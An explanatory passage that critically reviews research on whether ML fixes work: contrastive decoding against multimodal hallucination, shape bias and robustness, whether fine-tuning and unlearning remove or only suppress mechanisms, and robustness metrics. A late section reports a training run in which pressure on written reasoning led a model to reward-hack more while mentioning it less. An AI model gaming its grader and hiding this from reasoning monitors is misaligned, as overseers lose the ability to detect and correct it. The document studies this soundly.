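Suppose a picture shows a plate but no fork. "Fork" scores 3.0 on the original input and 3.5 on the distorted one, while "plate" scores 2.8 on the original and 1.0 on the distorted one. With α = 1, "fork" gets 6.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 and "plate" gets 5.6 − 1.0 = 4.6, so "plate" now ranks above "fork".

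Three well-known versions distort the input differently. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the picture that seem least important. All three also apply a plausibility rule, which excludes any token whose probability given the undistorted input is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, usually a tenth.

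### More answers of "yes"

Much of the evidence for these methods came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which should be answered "yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined how the methods raised the score. The table shows results on two sets of questions for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The model used greedy decoding, which means it always chose its most probable answer.

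| Questions | Accuracy, without → with VCD | Answers of "yes", without → with VCD |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 46.4% |
| GQA, objects chosen to mislead | 80.9% → 78.0% | 54.0% → 63.3% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often in both cases. This helped when the model had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt when it had already done so too often. The distorted picture was meant to make the model hallucinate, but it mostly made the model answer "no", and subtracting that bias pushed the answers towards "yes". This can add hallucinations, since every false "yes" on POPE is one.

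Yin and colleagues then tried two sham fixes that could not improve the model's visual perception. Instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible raised accuracy on the COCO questions from 87.1% to 87.6%. Changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised it to 89.6%, higher than with VCD.

Many published comparisons did not use greedy decoding but sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, and the plausibility rule affects the results of sampling. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling produces the wrong answer, "yes", 8.8% of the time. The rule usually excludes any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability. Here that cutoff is 9.12%, so the model always answers "no".

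Yin and colleagues tested the rule alone with three models on three sets of GQA questions. Their nine results average to a gain of 1.4 percentage points for the rule, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. They conclude that the rule accounts for nearly all of the gains. This conclusion is reasonable for SID and ICD, but it leaves about 0.6 points of VCD's gain unexplained. They also write that the rule's benefit is about 2.5 points, but their results range from 1.2 to 1.6.

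### Does the correction target hallucinations?

The shams show that other methods can produce the same gain, but not what contrastive decoding does to individual answers. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), using 9,000 POPE questions and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Among the model's "yes" answers, they compared about 260 hallucinations with 3,453 correct answers. A useful correction should push the hallucinations towards "no" and leave the correct answers unchanged.

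They measured the correction in log-odds, where a positive value is a push towards "yes" and a negative value is a push towards "no". Selectivity is the probability that a random hallucination receives a lower value than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Selectivity | Average push, hallucinations | Average push, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
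| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". ICD pushed them slightly in the right direction, but the median answer was 3.16 log-odds away from changing, so a push of 0.17 rarely changes the answer. Bendre and colleagues' explanation is that the distorted run still contains much of the information about whether the object is present, so subtracting one run from the other removes most of that information.

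A null result like VCD's can also come from an insensitive test. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built a correction that was selective by design, and the test measured its selectivity at 0.88. The test could also detect selective effects 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average corrections.

The researchers describe the correction as unrelated to hallucination, which fits VCD but is too strong for SID. SID's selectivity of 0.691 is clearly above chance, even though hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in its correction. This weak relation did not lead to better answers. When the researchers replaced each correction with the method's own average, the same number for every question, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. A constant contains no information about any particular picture, so the gains on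 POPE do not require such information.

### Replacing the correction with noise

POPE allows only two answers, so Bendre and colleagues also had the model write descriptions of 500 pictures. As a control, they replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the plausibility rule.

| Method of choosing words | Descriptions with an invented object |
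|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule | 53.4% |
| VCD | 57.2% |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4% |
| SID | 51.8% |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

VCD had almost no gain to explain. SID improved on ordinary sampling by 5.6 points, but noise of the same size improved on ordinary sampling by 5.9, so none of SID's gain can be credited to the diagnosed mechanism. The noise probably has no benefit of its own, because its lead of about 2 points over the plausibility rule alone could easily be chance with only 500 pictures.

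Greedy decoding produced the fewest descriptions with invented objects in all three models that Bendre and colleagues tested. They conclude that the plausibility rule works by making sampling resemble greedy decoding. The rule clearly has this effect at its strictest setting, where the vocabulary of LLaVA's answers overlapped with that of greedy answers by 97%. At the usual setting, the overlap was only 41%, compared with 34% for ordinary sampling. Removing unlikely words may therefore help even when the text still differs considerably from greedy output.

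They also report that the correction raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them. This count is skewed because it covers only words the model wrote, and the model is more likely to write a word whose score has gone up. A fairer count covers the ten most likely words at each step. By that count, SID on LLaVA worked as intended, raising the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowering those of 61.2% of the invented ones. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, the scores of most real objects and most invented objects moved in the same direction.

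The noise test and the analysis of individual "yes" answers both used only LLaVA-v1.5-7B. A contrastive method might still work in another model if the method's distorted run lost the information about which objects are present. To show this, the method would have to beat both greedy decoding and matched noise.

### Photographs in the style of paintings

Besides using controls, researchers can vary the intervention and check whether robustness changes with the mechanism. If it doesn't, something else about the intervention probably caused the gain.

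In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise objects mainly by texture. Their test used "cue-conflict" pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They scored a network as follows:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

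People average about 0.96 on shape bias, a measure of how often they classify objects by shape rather than texture, while most networks score much lower. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings, which keeps the outlines of objects but makes texture a poor clue. Shape bias increased, and so did robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. Many researchers concluded that reliance on shape had caused the robustness.

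But the new pictures were also much more varied. To separate the two explanations, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures that combined shape, texture and style in different ways (*Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*). One set contained only edge maps, line drawings made from the photographs, which keep the shapes but remove almost all texture. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary photographs from 20 classes. The table gives the number of shape-based answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and the average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

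| Training pictures | Painting styles added? | Shape answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | 11 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | No | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | Yes | 34 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | Yes | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | Yes | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | Yes | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape-based answers, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by 2.7 points. The most robust of the six networks used shape less than all the others except the one trained only on photographs. Across the six, the correlation between shape-based answers and robustness was −0.04. All four networks trained with added styles were more robust than the two trained without them.

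Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style variation caused the robustness and that shape bias was largely a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings. The results with blended pictures suggest that keeping some of the look of a real photograph also helps.

One weakness of the comparison is that edge maps may teach a network to use shape differently than stylised photographs do. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, object that edges alone convey little about shape when an object is partly hidden. A network could therefore rely heavily on edges and still lack the kind of shape recognition that works on noisy images.

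Mummadi and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary networks do learn robust features. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift its internal signals, using pictures with the same type of corruption as the test pictures. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, which suggests that the network had already learned useful features but gave them too little weight. The method is not a practical fix, because it requires knowing the corruption in advance.

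### Shape bias in larger comparisons

Six networks are too few to establish a general rule. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. It tested them on ordinary photographs, corrupted pictures, drawings and other renditions, and pictures altered to fool the network. No single bias explained performance across all these tests. On ordinary photographs, networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate.

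Several correlations between bias and robustness from earlier studies disappeared when the networks compared had the same architecture. Others held only within one group of networks, often those trained on deliberately misleading images. In either case, a difference in architecture or training method may have influenced both bias and robustness. Mediation analysis has to rule out such common causes.

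Golpayegani and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with 39 kinds of altered pictures. As shape bias increased, robustness to changes of style usually rose, but robustness to noise and similar damage fell. Part of the rise may come from the study's design, because one of the five style tests was the cue-conflict set they also used to measure shape bias. The fall is harder to explain this way, and it is the opposite of what the original explanation predicts for noise.

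### Was texture the right diagnosis?

The studies discussed so far are based on the view that ordinary networks rely on texture, and they test whether changing this helps. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that view in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that cue-conflict pictures favour texture because it covers the background as well as the object, and that the textures often contain recognisable pieces of shape. Human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to use shape.

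They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of making two cues compete. They weakened texture by smoothing the surfaces in a picture, and shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local parts such as an ear or a wheel.

| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
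|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

The figures are percentages of the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

Comparing 80% with 28% overstates their case because the two treatments differ in strength. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. More thorough smoothing might have done more harm. The shuffle result alone is stronger evidence. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should still have performed well. But the cuts also create artificial edges, which may account for some of the loss.

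*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem, which is that the shape-bias score is only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at texture, with no improvement at shape. The pictures are often unclear too. When people tried to name the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes.

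Kim and colleagues made a new set of pictures that each show either a shape or a texture, and scored networks on the two cues separately. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those that recognised both cues better were also more accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks with a stronger relative preference for shape were also more accurate, the reverse of the result with cue-conflict pictures. The negative relation that Gavrikov and Keuper found may therefore depend partly on how they measured shape bias.

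The new measure needs more independent testing. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for each training method, so it could reflect their assumptions. They also used different object classes for shape and for texture.

These doubts affect the evidence for the original explanation more than the evidence against it. As well as using cue-conflict pictures, Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, using only photographs that all the networks had classified correctly when intact. Accuracy fell to 67% for the network trained on photographs, 38% for the one trained on stylised photographs and 34% for the one trained on edge maps. On this measure too, training on edge maps increased reliance on shape at least as much as training on stylised photographs did, but without the gain in robustness.

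Kim and colleagues relate their scores to ordinary accuracy but not to robustness. Applying their measure to Mummadi and colleagues' six networks would show whether edge maps made the network better at recognising shapes or only worse at recognising textures. If it only became worse at recognising textures, the edge-map experiment would provide little evidence on whether better shape recognition improves robustness.

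## Whether the mechanism was removed or only suppressed

Splitting a gain by route shows how much of it came from changing the mechanism, but not whether the old mechanism is still in the model. Suppose a fourth team retrains the cow classifier. The network keeps its old background signal, +2 for grass and −2 for anything else, but gains a new unit that contributes the opposite amounts. The two cancel, so the classifier gives the same sum as the background team's on every picture, including the empty meadow, a held-out trigger. But if later training more than halves the new unit's contribution, the fourth team's classifier will miss cows on beaches again.

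To test whether a mechanism has survived, researchers probe the activations for it, measure how quickly the old behaviour returns under further training, and check whether a path of low loss joins the old weights to the new ones.

### Wrappers

The new unit is a small change on top of a computation that stays intact. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change a wrapper. If f is the old computation and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

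One study trained small transformers to count letters in strings. A marker told the model which letter to count, and in the most lopsided version this was "a" 99.9% of the time and "b" only 0.1%. The models were then fine-tuned to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get each answer right by counting "a" as before and adding a wrapper, g(n) = n + 1. Models fine-tuned this way failed on strings without the pattern and became much worse at counting "a".

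Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and damaged the newly learned ability. Removing so few neurons could hardly have taught the model to count, so the old ability must have survived. A linear probe could also read the number of "a"s from the activations. These results depended on fine-tuning at about a hundredth of the original learning rate. At a tenth of the original rate, the probe became less accurate in the lopsided version, which suggests that stronger fine-tuning can damage the old computation.

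The researchers then trained the models to count "a" again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had originally learned to count "b" instead, which reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after 4,500 iterations. Models that had once learned to count "a" needed 100 to 1,000 iterations if their original training had also included plenty of "b" counting, and about 3,000 in the lopsided version. Jain and colleagues say the ability revived after "only a few gradient steps", which is an exaggeration. In the lopsided version, where they found the clearest wrappers, relearning the old ability took only about a third fewer iterations than learning it for the first time.

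They ran a similar test on language models that write short children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers tried several ways of fine-tuning them to stop. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. Before any retraining, a classifier found twists in 12% of the control's stories. Four of the six fine-tuned models had evidently not stopped, with twists in 31% to 69% of their stories. The other two had also fallen to 12%, so they offer the fairest comparison. After 30 iterations of training on twists, these two models included twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 iterations, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. By 3,000 iterations, the control had caught up.

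This is what we would expect if the ability had survived, but the samples seem to be very small. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The difference between 44% and 31% would then be two stories.

If fine-tuning only adds a wrapper around the old computation, that could explain why safety training is easy to undo and why refusals fade once a reply has begun badly. But fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old computation intact. Guo and colleagues ran unlearning experiments on much larger models and found that retraining recovered far less of the unlearned knowledge after edits to the layers that look facts up than after edits guided by causal tracing.

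### How quickly should a new skill take to learn?

If a suppressed ability returns quickly with retraining, this is evidence that the mechanism survived only if a model that never had the ability would learn it more slowly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) report an extreme case without making this comparison. They trained a transformer with 810,496 parameters until it completed a secret sentence with a probability of 1.000. They edited different parts of the model to suppress the secret, then trained it on the secret again until the probability exceeded 0.90.

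| Edited part | Training steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix (determines what attention heads copy) | 1 |
| MLP | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP | 3 |
| Embeddings | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns after one step was never removed. The table doesn't establish this, because a small model may need only a few steps to learn a single sentence from scratch. In the first row, the unedited model took two steps to "recover" a secret it already knew, so a difference of one or two steps between edits means very little. There is also no control model trained on the same background text without the secret. If such a model also needed three steps to learn the secret, the quick return would not show whether the edits had left any of it behind.

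In the same model, setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero was the only intervention that both suppressed the secret and reduced a probe's accuracy to chance. If the last row of the table refers to that edit, the secret came back just as fast after the most thorough removal in the study, which is a further reason for doubt.

The edit withstood ordinary further training in this small model. Over 50 steps of training on background text, the edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.0026, and a randomly initialised model stayed below 0.016. Rupa and Andy cite other work with different findings, including a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data restored content that unlearning had appeared to remove.

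Guo and colleagues avoided much of the problem with direct relearning by testing their retrained models only on facts left out of the retraining. Unless it guessed luckily, a model that got those facts right must have retained something from before.

### Gender in word vectors

Researchers can use probes to look for a surviving cause without any retraining. An early example involves word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Vectors learned from ordinary text reflect stereotypes, and in 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender bias from them. They defined a word's bias by how far its vector points along a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They then subtracted that component from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition, which reduced the measured bias of those words to zero.

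Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained. They used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words to predict the direction of their original bias, and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on a second method, which confines gender to one coordinate of each word's vector during training and then drops that coordinate.

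| Test | Direction subtracted, before → after | Coordinate dropped, ordinary vectors → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original bias | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

Chance is 50% in both tests. The reason is that removing one direction changes most similarities between words very little. Let g be the gender direction, with length 1, and let w and v be the vectors of two words. After the subtraction, their similarity is:

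w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their similarity only to 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to other words that people associate with women.

Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening job applications could still pick up these associations. They did not test such a program, and their results leave some doubt about how much of the remaining signal is gender. Their most strongly biased words include "breastfeeding" and "petite" on one side and "training camp" and "rookie" on the other. These words differ in topic as well as in gender, so a classifier could separate many of them using information that any good set of word vectors has to keep. The tests do show that a score of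 zero on the original measure did not guarantee that the bias was gone.

### Better answers, more readable bias

Correcting word vectors at least made their bias harder to detect. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing language models made the bias easier to detect. The models' main task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often predict that it does if all its words appear in the first. This shortcut fails on "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

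The usual remedy is to train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, and then use it to reduce the influence of examples that the shortcut can solve. In one version, called debiased focal loss, the loss on each example is:

(1 − p_b)^γ × (ordinary loss)

Here p_b is the probability that the weak model assigns to the right answer, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p_b is 0.9 and 0.64 if p_b is 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut doesn't help.

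Mendelson and Belinkov applied several such methods to Google's language model BERT and trained a probe to tell whether a pair of sentences had overlapping words. They also measured compression, which is high when the probe can learn this distinction from few examples. The table includes a second method, confidence regularisation, which trains the model to imitate less confident answers on examples the shortcut can solve.

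| Model | Correct on misleading pairs | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Not tested | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Before fine-tuning | Not tested | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% | 88.8% | 3.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 53.2% | 92.3% | 4.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 74.0% | 93.0% | 4.9 |

In this table, the probe could read the shortcut most easily in the model that resisted it best. The relation isn't exact, since confidence regularisation produced nearly the same compression as debiased focal loss but improved performance on misleading pairs much less. The score after ordinary fine-tuning also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

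One possible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. The fourth team's classifier works this way, because its new unit must respond to grass to cancel the grass signal. Finding grass in that network with a probe doesn't establish whether the signal causes or prevents errors. The better probe scores therefore show that training did not erase the information about overlap, but not that the models still used it as a shortcut.

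### Is the information still in use?

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. Rupa and Andy did this with Pythia-70M, a small language model that can recite passages such as software licences from memory. They trained a probe on several memorised passages and reworded versions of them, then tested it on a passage it had not seen, so it had to detect something that memorised passages have in common.

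The probe worked best in the fourth of six layers, where it beat a control probe by 64.3 percentage points. The control probe was trained to distinguish two sets of reworded passages. When the researchers subtracted the main probe's direction from the hidden states in that layer, its advantage fell to 16.1 points, but the model still recited the memorised passages. The average log-probability of a token in those passages fell by at most 0.116, so a typical token became at most about 11% less likely.

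Recitation therefore doesn't depend on that direction in that layer. The model may still use this information when it recites, because later layers partly rebuilt the signal. Subtracting the direction in every layer at once, with random directions as a control, would be a better test.

Comparing a repaired model with one that never learned the information can show whether the repair left traces of it. Rupa and Andy did this with small models trained on nine secrets. They trained a "clean" model on the secrets' openings, but with a different random continuation every time, so there was nothing to memorise. They then trained a model that had memorised the secrets to imitate the clean model's output. The probability it assigned to the secrets fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, and it predicted other text as well as the clean model did. But a probe in its third layer still separated memorised from control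 openings with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 58.9% in the clean model.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a high probe score alone, because the two models behaved almost identically and only the one that had memorised text carried the signal. But the probe detected only that the model had once memorised a passage. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could extract the secrets from what remained.

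Secrets planted for an experiment may also differ from text that a model memorises in ordinary training. When Rupa and Andy planted a secret in Pythia-70M by fine-tuning, the probe they had trained on naturally memorised passages scored at chance (50.0%) on it in almost every layer. Results from small models with planted secrets may therefore not carry over to larger models and the text they memorised in training.

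### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't read the information where researchers looked. Rupa and Andy trained Mistral-7B to recite less by pushing its representations of memorised and reworded passages together along the probe's direction. The accuracy of new probes fell from 98.8–100% to 50.0–71.4% in the five layers they treated, but a probe still reached 88.1% in an untreated layer. An auditor who checked only the treated layers could conclude that the signal had almost gone. These figures are rough because they rest on five passages.

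Probe accuracy far below chance can also be mistaken for evidence of removal. In GPT-2 Medium, researchers removed two directions associated with memorisation, after which a new probe classified only 6.1% of the held-out examples correctly. They point out that reversing the probe's answers would give 93.9% accuracy, so the information must still be there.

The reversal could also be a by-product of how they tested it. Let dᵢ be the difference between the hidden states of memorised passage i and its reworded version. Suppose that the removal makes these differences average to zero over all n passages. The average over every passage except j is then:

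−dⱼ / (n − 1)

This points the wrong way for passage j, so a probe trained on the other passages would tend to misclassify j. The same would happen to each passage in turn, even if the passages no longer had anything in common. Testing the probe on passages not used in the removal would show whether reversing its answers works.

### Paths between old and new weights

The third test compares the weights themselves. If θ₀ is the set of weights before an intervention and θ₁ the set after it, the straight path between them is:

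θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, with t running from 0 to 1

Researchers build the model at several points along the path and measure its loss. There is a barrier if the loss at any of these points is higher than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

Earlier work had shown that paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether this holds when the networks rely on different features. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, two classifiers that respond to shape and ignore the background are similar. Two models are mechanistically connected if the loss along the path between them also stays low on altered data, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds.

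The researchers tested this with ResNet-18, an image classifier, and small pictures. In one version of the training data, they added a small box to each picture, and the box's location indicated the correct label. A network trained on these pictures relied on the box, while one trained without boxes ignored it. The researchers could not find a straight path of low loss between the two networks. They easily found curved paths, but the models along them did not keep the loss low on the altered pictures.

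They also checked whether the barrier had a harmless cause. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not what it computes. A network halfway between the swapped and unswapped versions has two blended neurons and may perform badly. The barrier remained even after they matched the neurons of the two networks as well as possible.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that two models must rely on different features if no straight path of low loss connects them, even after their neurons are reordered. Fine-tuned models usually do have such a path back to the original, so the researchers warn that fine-tuning on clean data may fail to remove a model's reliance on a misleading feature.

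The warning is reasonable, but a straight path without a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanism is unchanged. The original cow classifier gives the background a weight of 2, and the background team's classifier gives it 0. Halfway between them the weight is 1, so a cow on grass scores +2 and an empty beach scores −2. Ordinary pictures like these are labeled correctly all along the path. But a cow on a beach scores −1 + 2t, where t is the fraction of the way from the original classifier, so it is misclassified over the first half of the path. A barrier is evidence of a changed mechanism, but the lack of one leaves the question open unless researchers also measure the loss on altered data.

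The contents of the clean data also matter. If the clean pictures have no boxes, the model has to learn to recognise objects without them, but it isn't trained to ignore a box and may follow one again as soon as it appears. Training on pictures with boxes in random places would penalise relying on them, as the background team's random backgrounds did for grass. A small learning rate adds to the problem by keeping the weights close to where they started.

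Lubana and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that looks for weights without a straight path back to the original weights. On their artificial datasets, it reduced reliance on misleading features more than several earlier methods did. The boxes used as misleading features were designed to be very easy to learn, so the results may differ for features that are harder to separate from the rest of a picture.

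### When only the visible sign disappears

An intervention can also hide a failure from people looking for it. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. Google analysed this small existing run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of such training.

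During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to words, so it doesn't mean that the model openly discussed 61% fewer hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would fall by only about 10%, from about 89 to 80, while the number that it didn't mention would rise about fourfold, from 11 to 46. The model may have described some of those 46 in less obvious words.

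Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grading process had no access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which may have increased simply because it earned a higher score.

A decision to take a shortcut affects both the model's written reasoning and the solution it submits. The pressure acted on the reasoning, so the model could avoid that pressure by not mentioning the shortcut and still benefit from using it. Anyone who judged the intervention by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

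## Whether the repair holds under new conditions

Once a classifier passes the beach test, researchers can test it in four further ways, and a diagnosis predicts a different result for each.

| New test | Example for the cow classifier | Should repairing the background mechanism help? |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same trigger | Other cows on other beaches | Yes, but so should a fix that only reduces the symptom |
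| Held-out triggers of the same mechanism | Empty meadows | Yes |
| Other failure modes | Cows in fog | Not necessarily |
| Inputs from an opponent who adapts to the fix | Whatever the repaired classifier still gets wrong | Only against pictures that exploit the background |

Held-out triggers are the most informative test of a diagnosis, because rival explanations rarely predict the same result. The inputs that produced attention sinks without exact repetition were one such test. A failure that involves a different mechanism doesn't count against the repair. For example, recovery training for refusals barely helped in gradual conversations, possibly because those failures involve a different mechanism. So a model can remain fragile in most other ways even when the diagnosis is correct and the repair is complete.

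### Effective robustness

Some fixes simply make a model better at its task, which also raises its score on unfamiliar data. To separate this from a gain in robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model's accuracy on shifted data with what its accuracy on ordinary data predicts. If acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary data and acc₂(f) its accuracy on shifted data, then:

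effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The function β maps a model's ordinary accuracy to its expected accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 standard classifiers, trained on ImageNet without techniques meant to improve robustness. They converted the accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line.

They also define relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy from the original model f to the fixed model f′:

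relative robustness = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose a standard model's odds of answering correctly are half as high on shifted data as on ordinary data. A model with 75% accuracy on ordinary data has odds of 3 to 1, so we expect odds of 1.5 to 1 on shifted data, or 60% accuracy. The table compares three hypothetical fixes for such a model.

| Fix | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
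|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | – |
| Longer training | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | +6.7 |
| Varied backgrounds | 75% | 65% | 60% | +5 | +5 |
| Heavily distorted pictures | 60% | 55% | 42.9% | +12.1 | −5 |

Longer training raises shifted accuracy the most but adds no effective robustness, since any standard model with the same 80% accuracy on ordinary data would do equally well. A model trained on heavily distorted pictures loses less accuracy than expected when the data change, but it is less accurate than the original on both ordinary and shifted data. A useful fix needs to improve both shifted accuracy and effective robustness.

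Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set, a model's accuracy on the original set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, to two decimals). Most techniques designed to improve robustness did not improve it on unmodified photographs from new sources. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more pictures, but their effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what the original test predicts, was only about 1 to 2 points. More data didn't guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.23.

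The last row of the invented table also resembles a real result. Networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pictures averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness on two tests with neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks trained this way averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points of relative robustness.

Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments with painting styles. The networks in those experiments were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so general improvement can't explain the gain in robustness. But the corruptions were artificial, so the gain might not carry over to photographs from a new source.

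Effective robustness also depends on the models used to set the baseline. It doesn't identify the cause of a gain, so it can't replace a control intervention.

### Worst-group accuracy

An average can conceal a failure on a rare kind of input. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by dividing the test data into groups and reporting only the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of (accuracy on g)

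Suppose the company tests its classifiers on 1,000 photographs: 480 cows on grass, 480 empty beaches, 20 cows on beaches and 20 empty meadows.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Cows on beaches | Empty meadows | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cut-off team | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Background team | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur team | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

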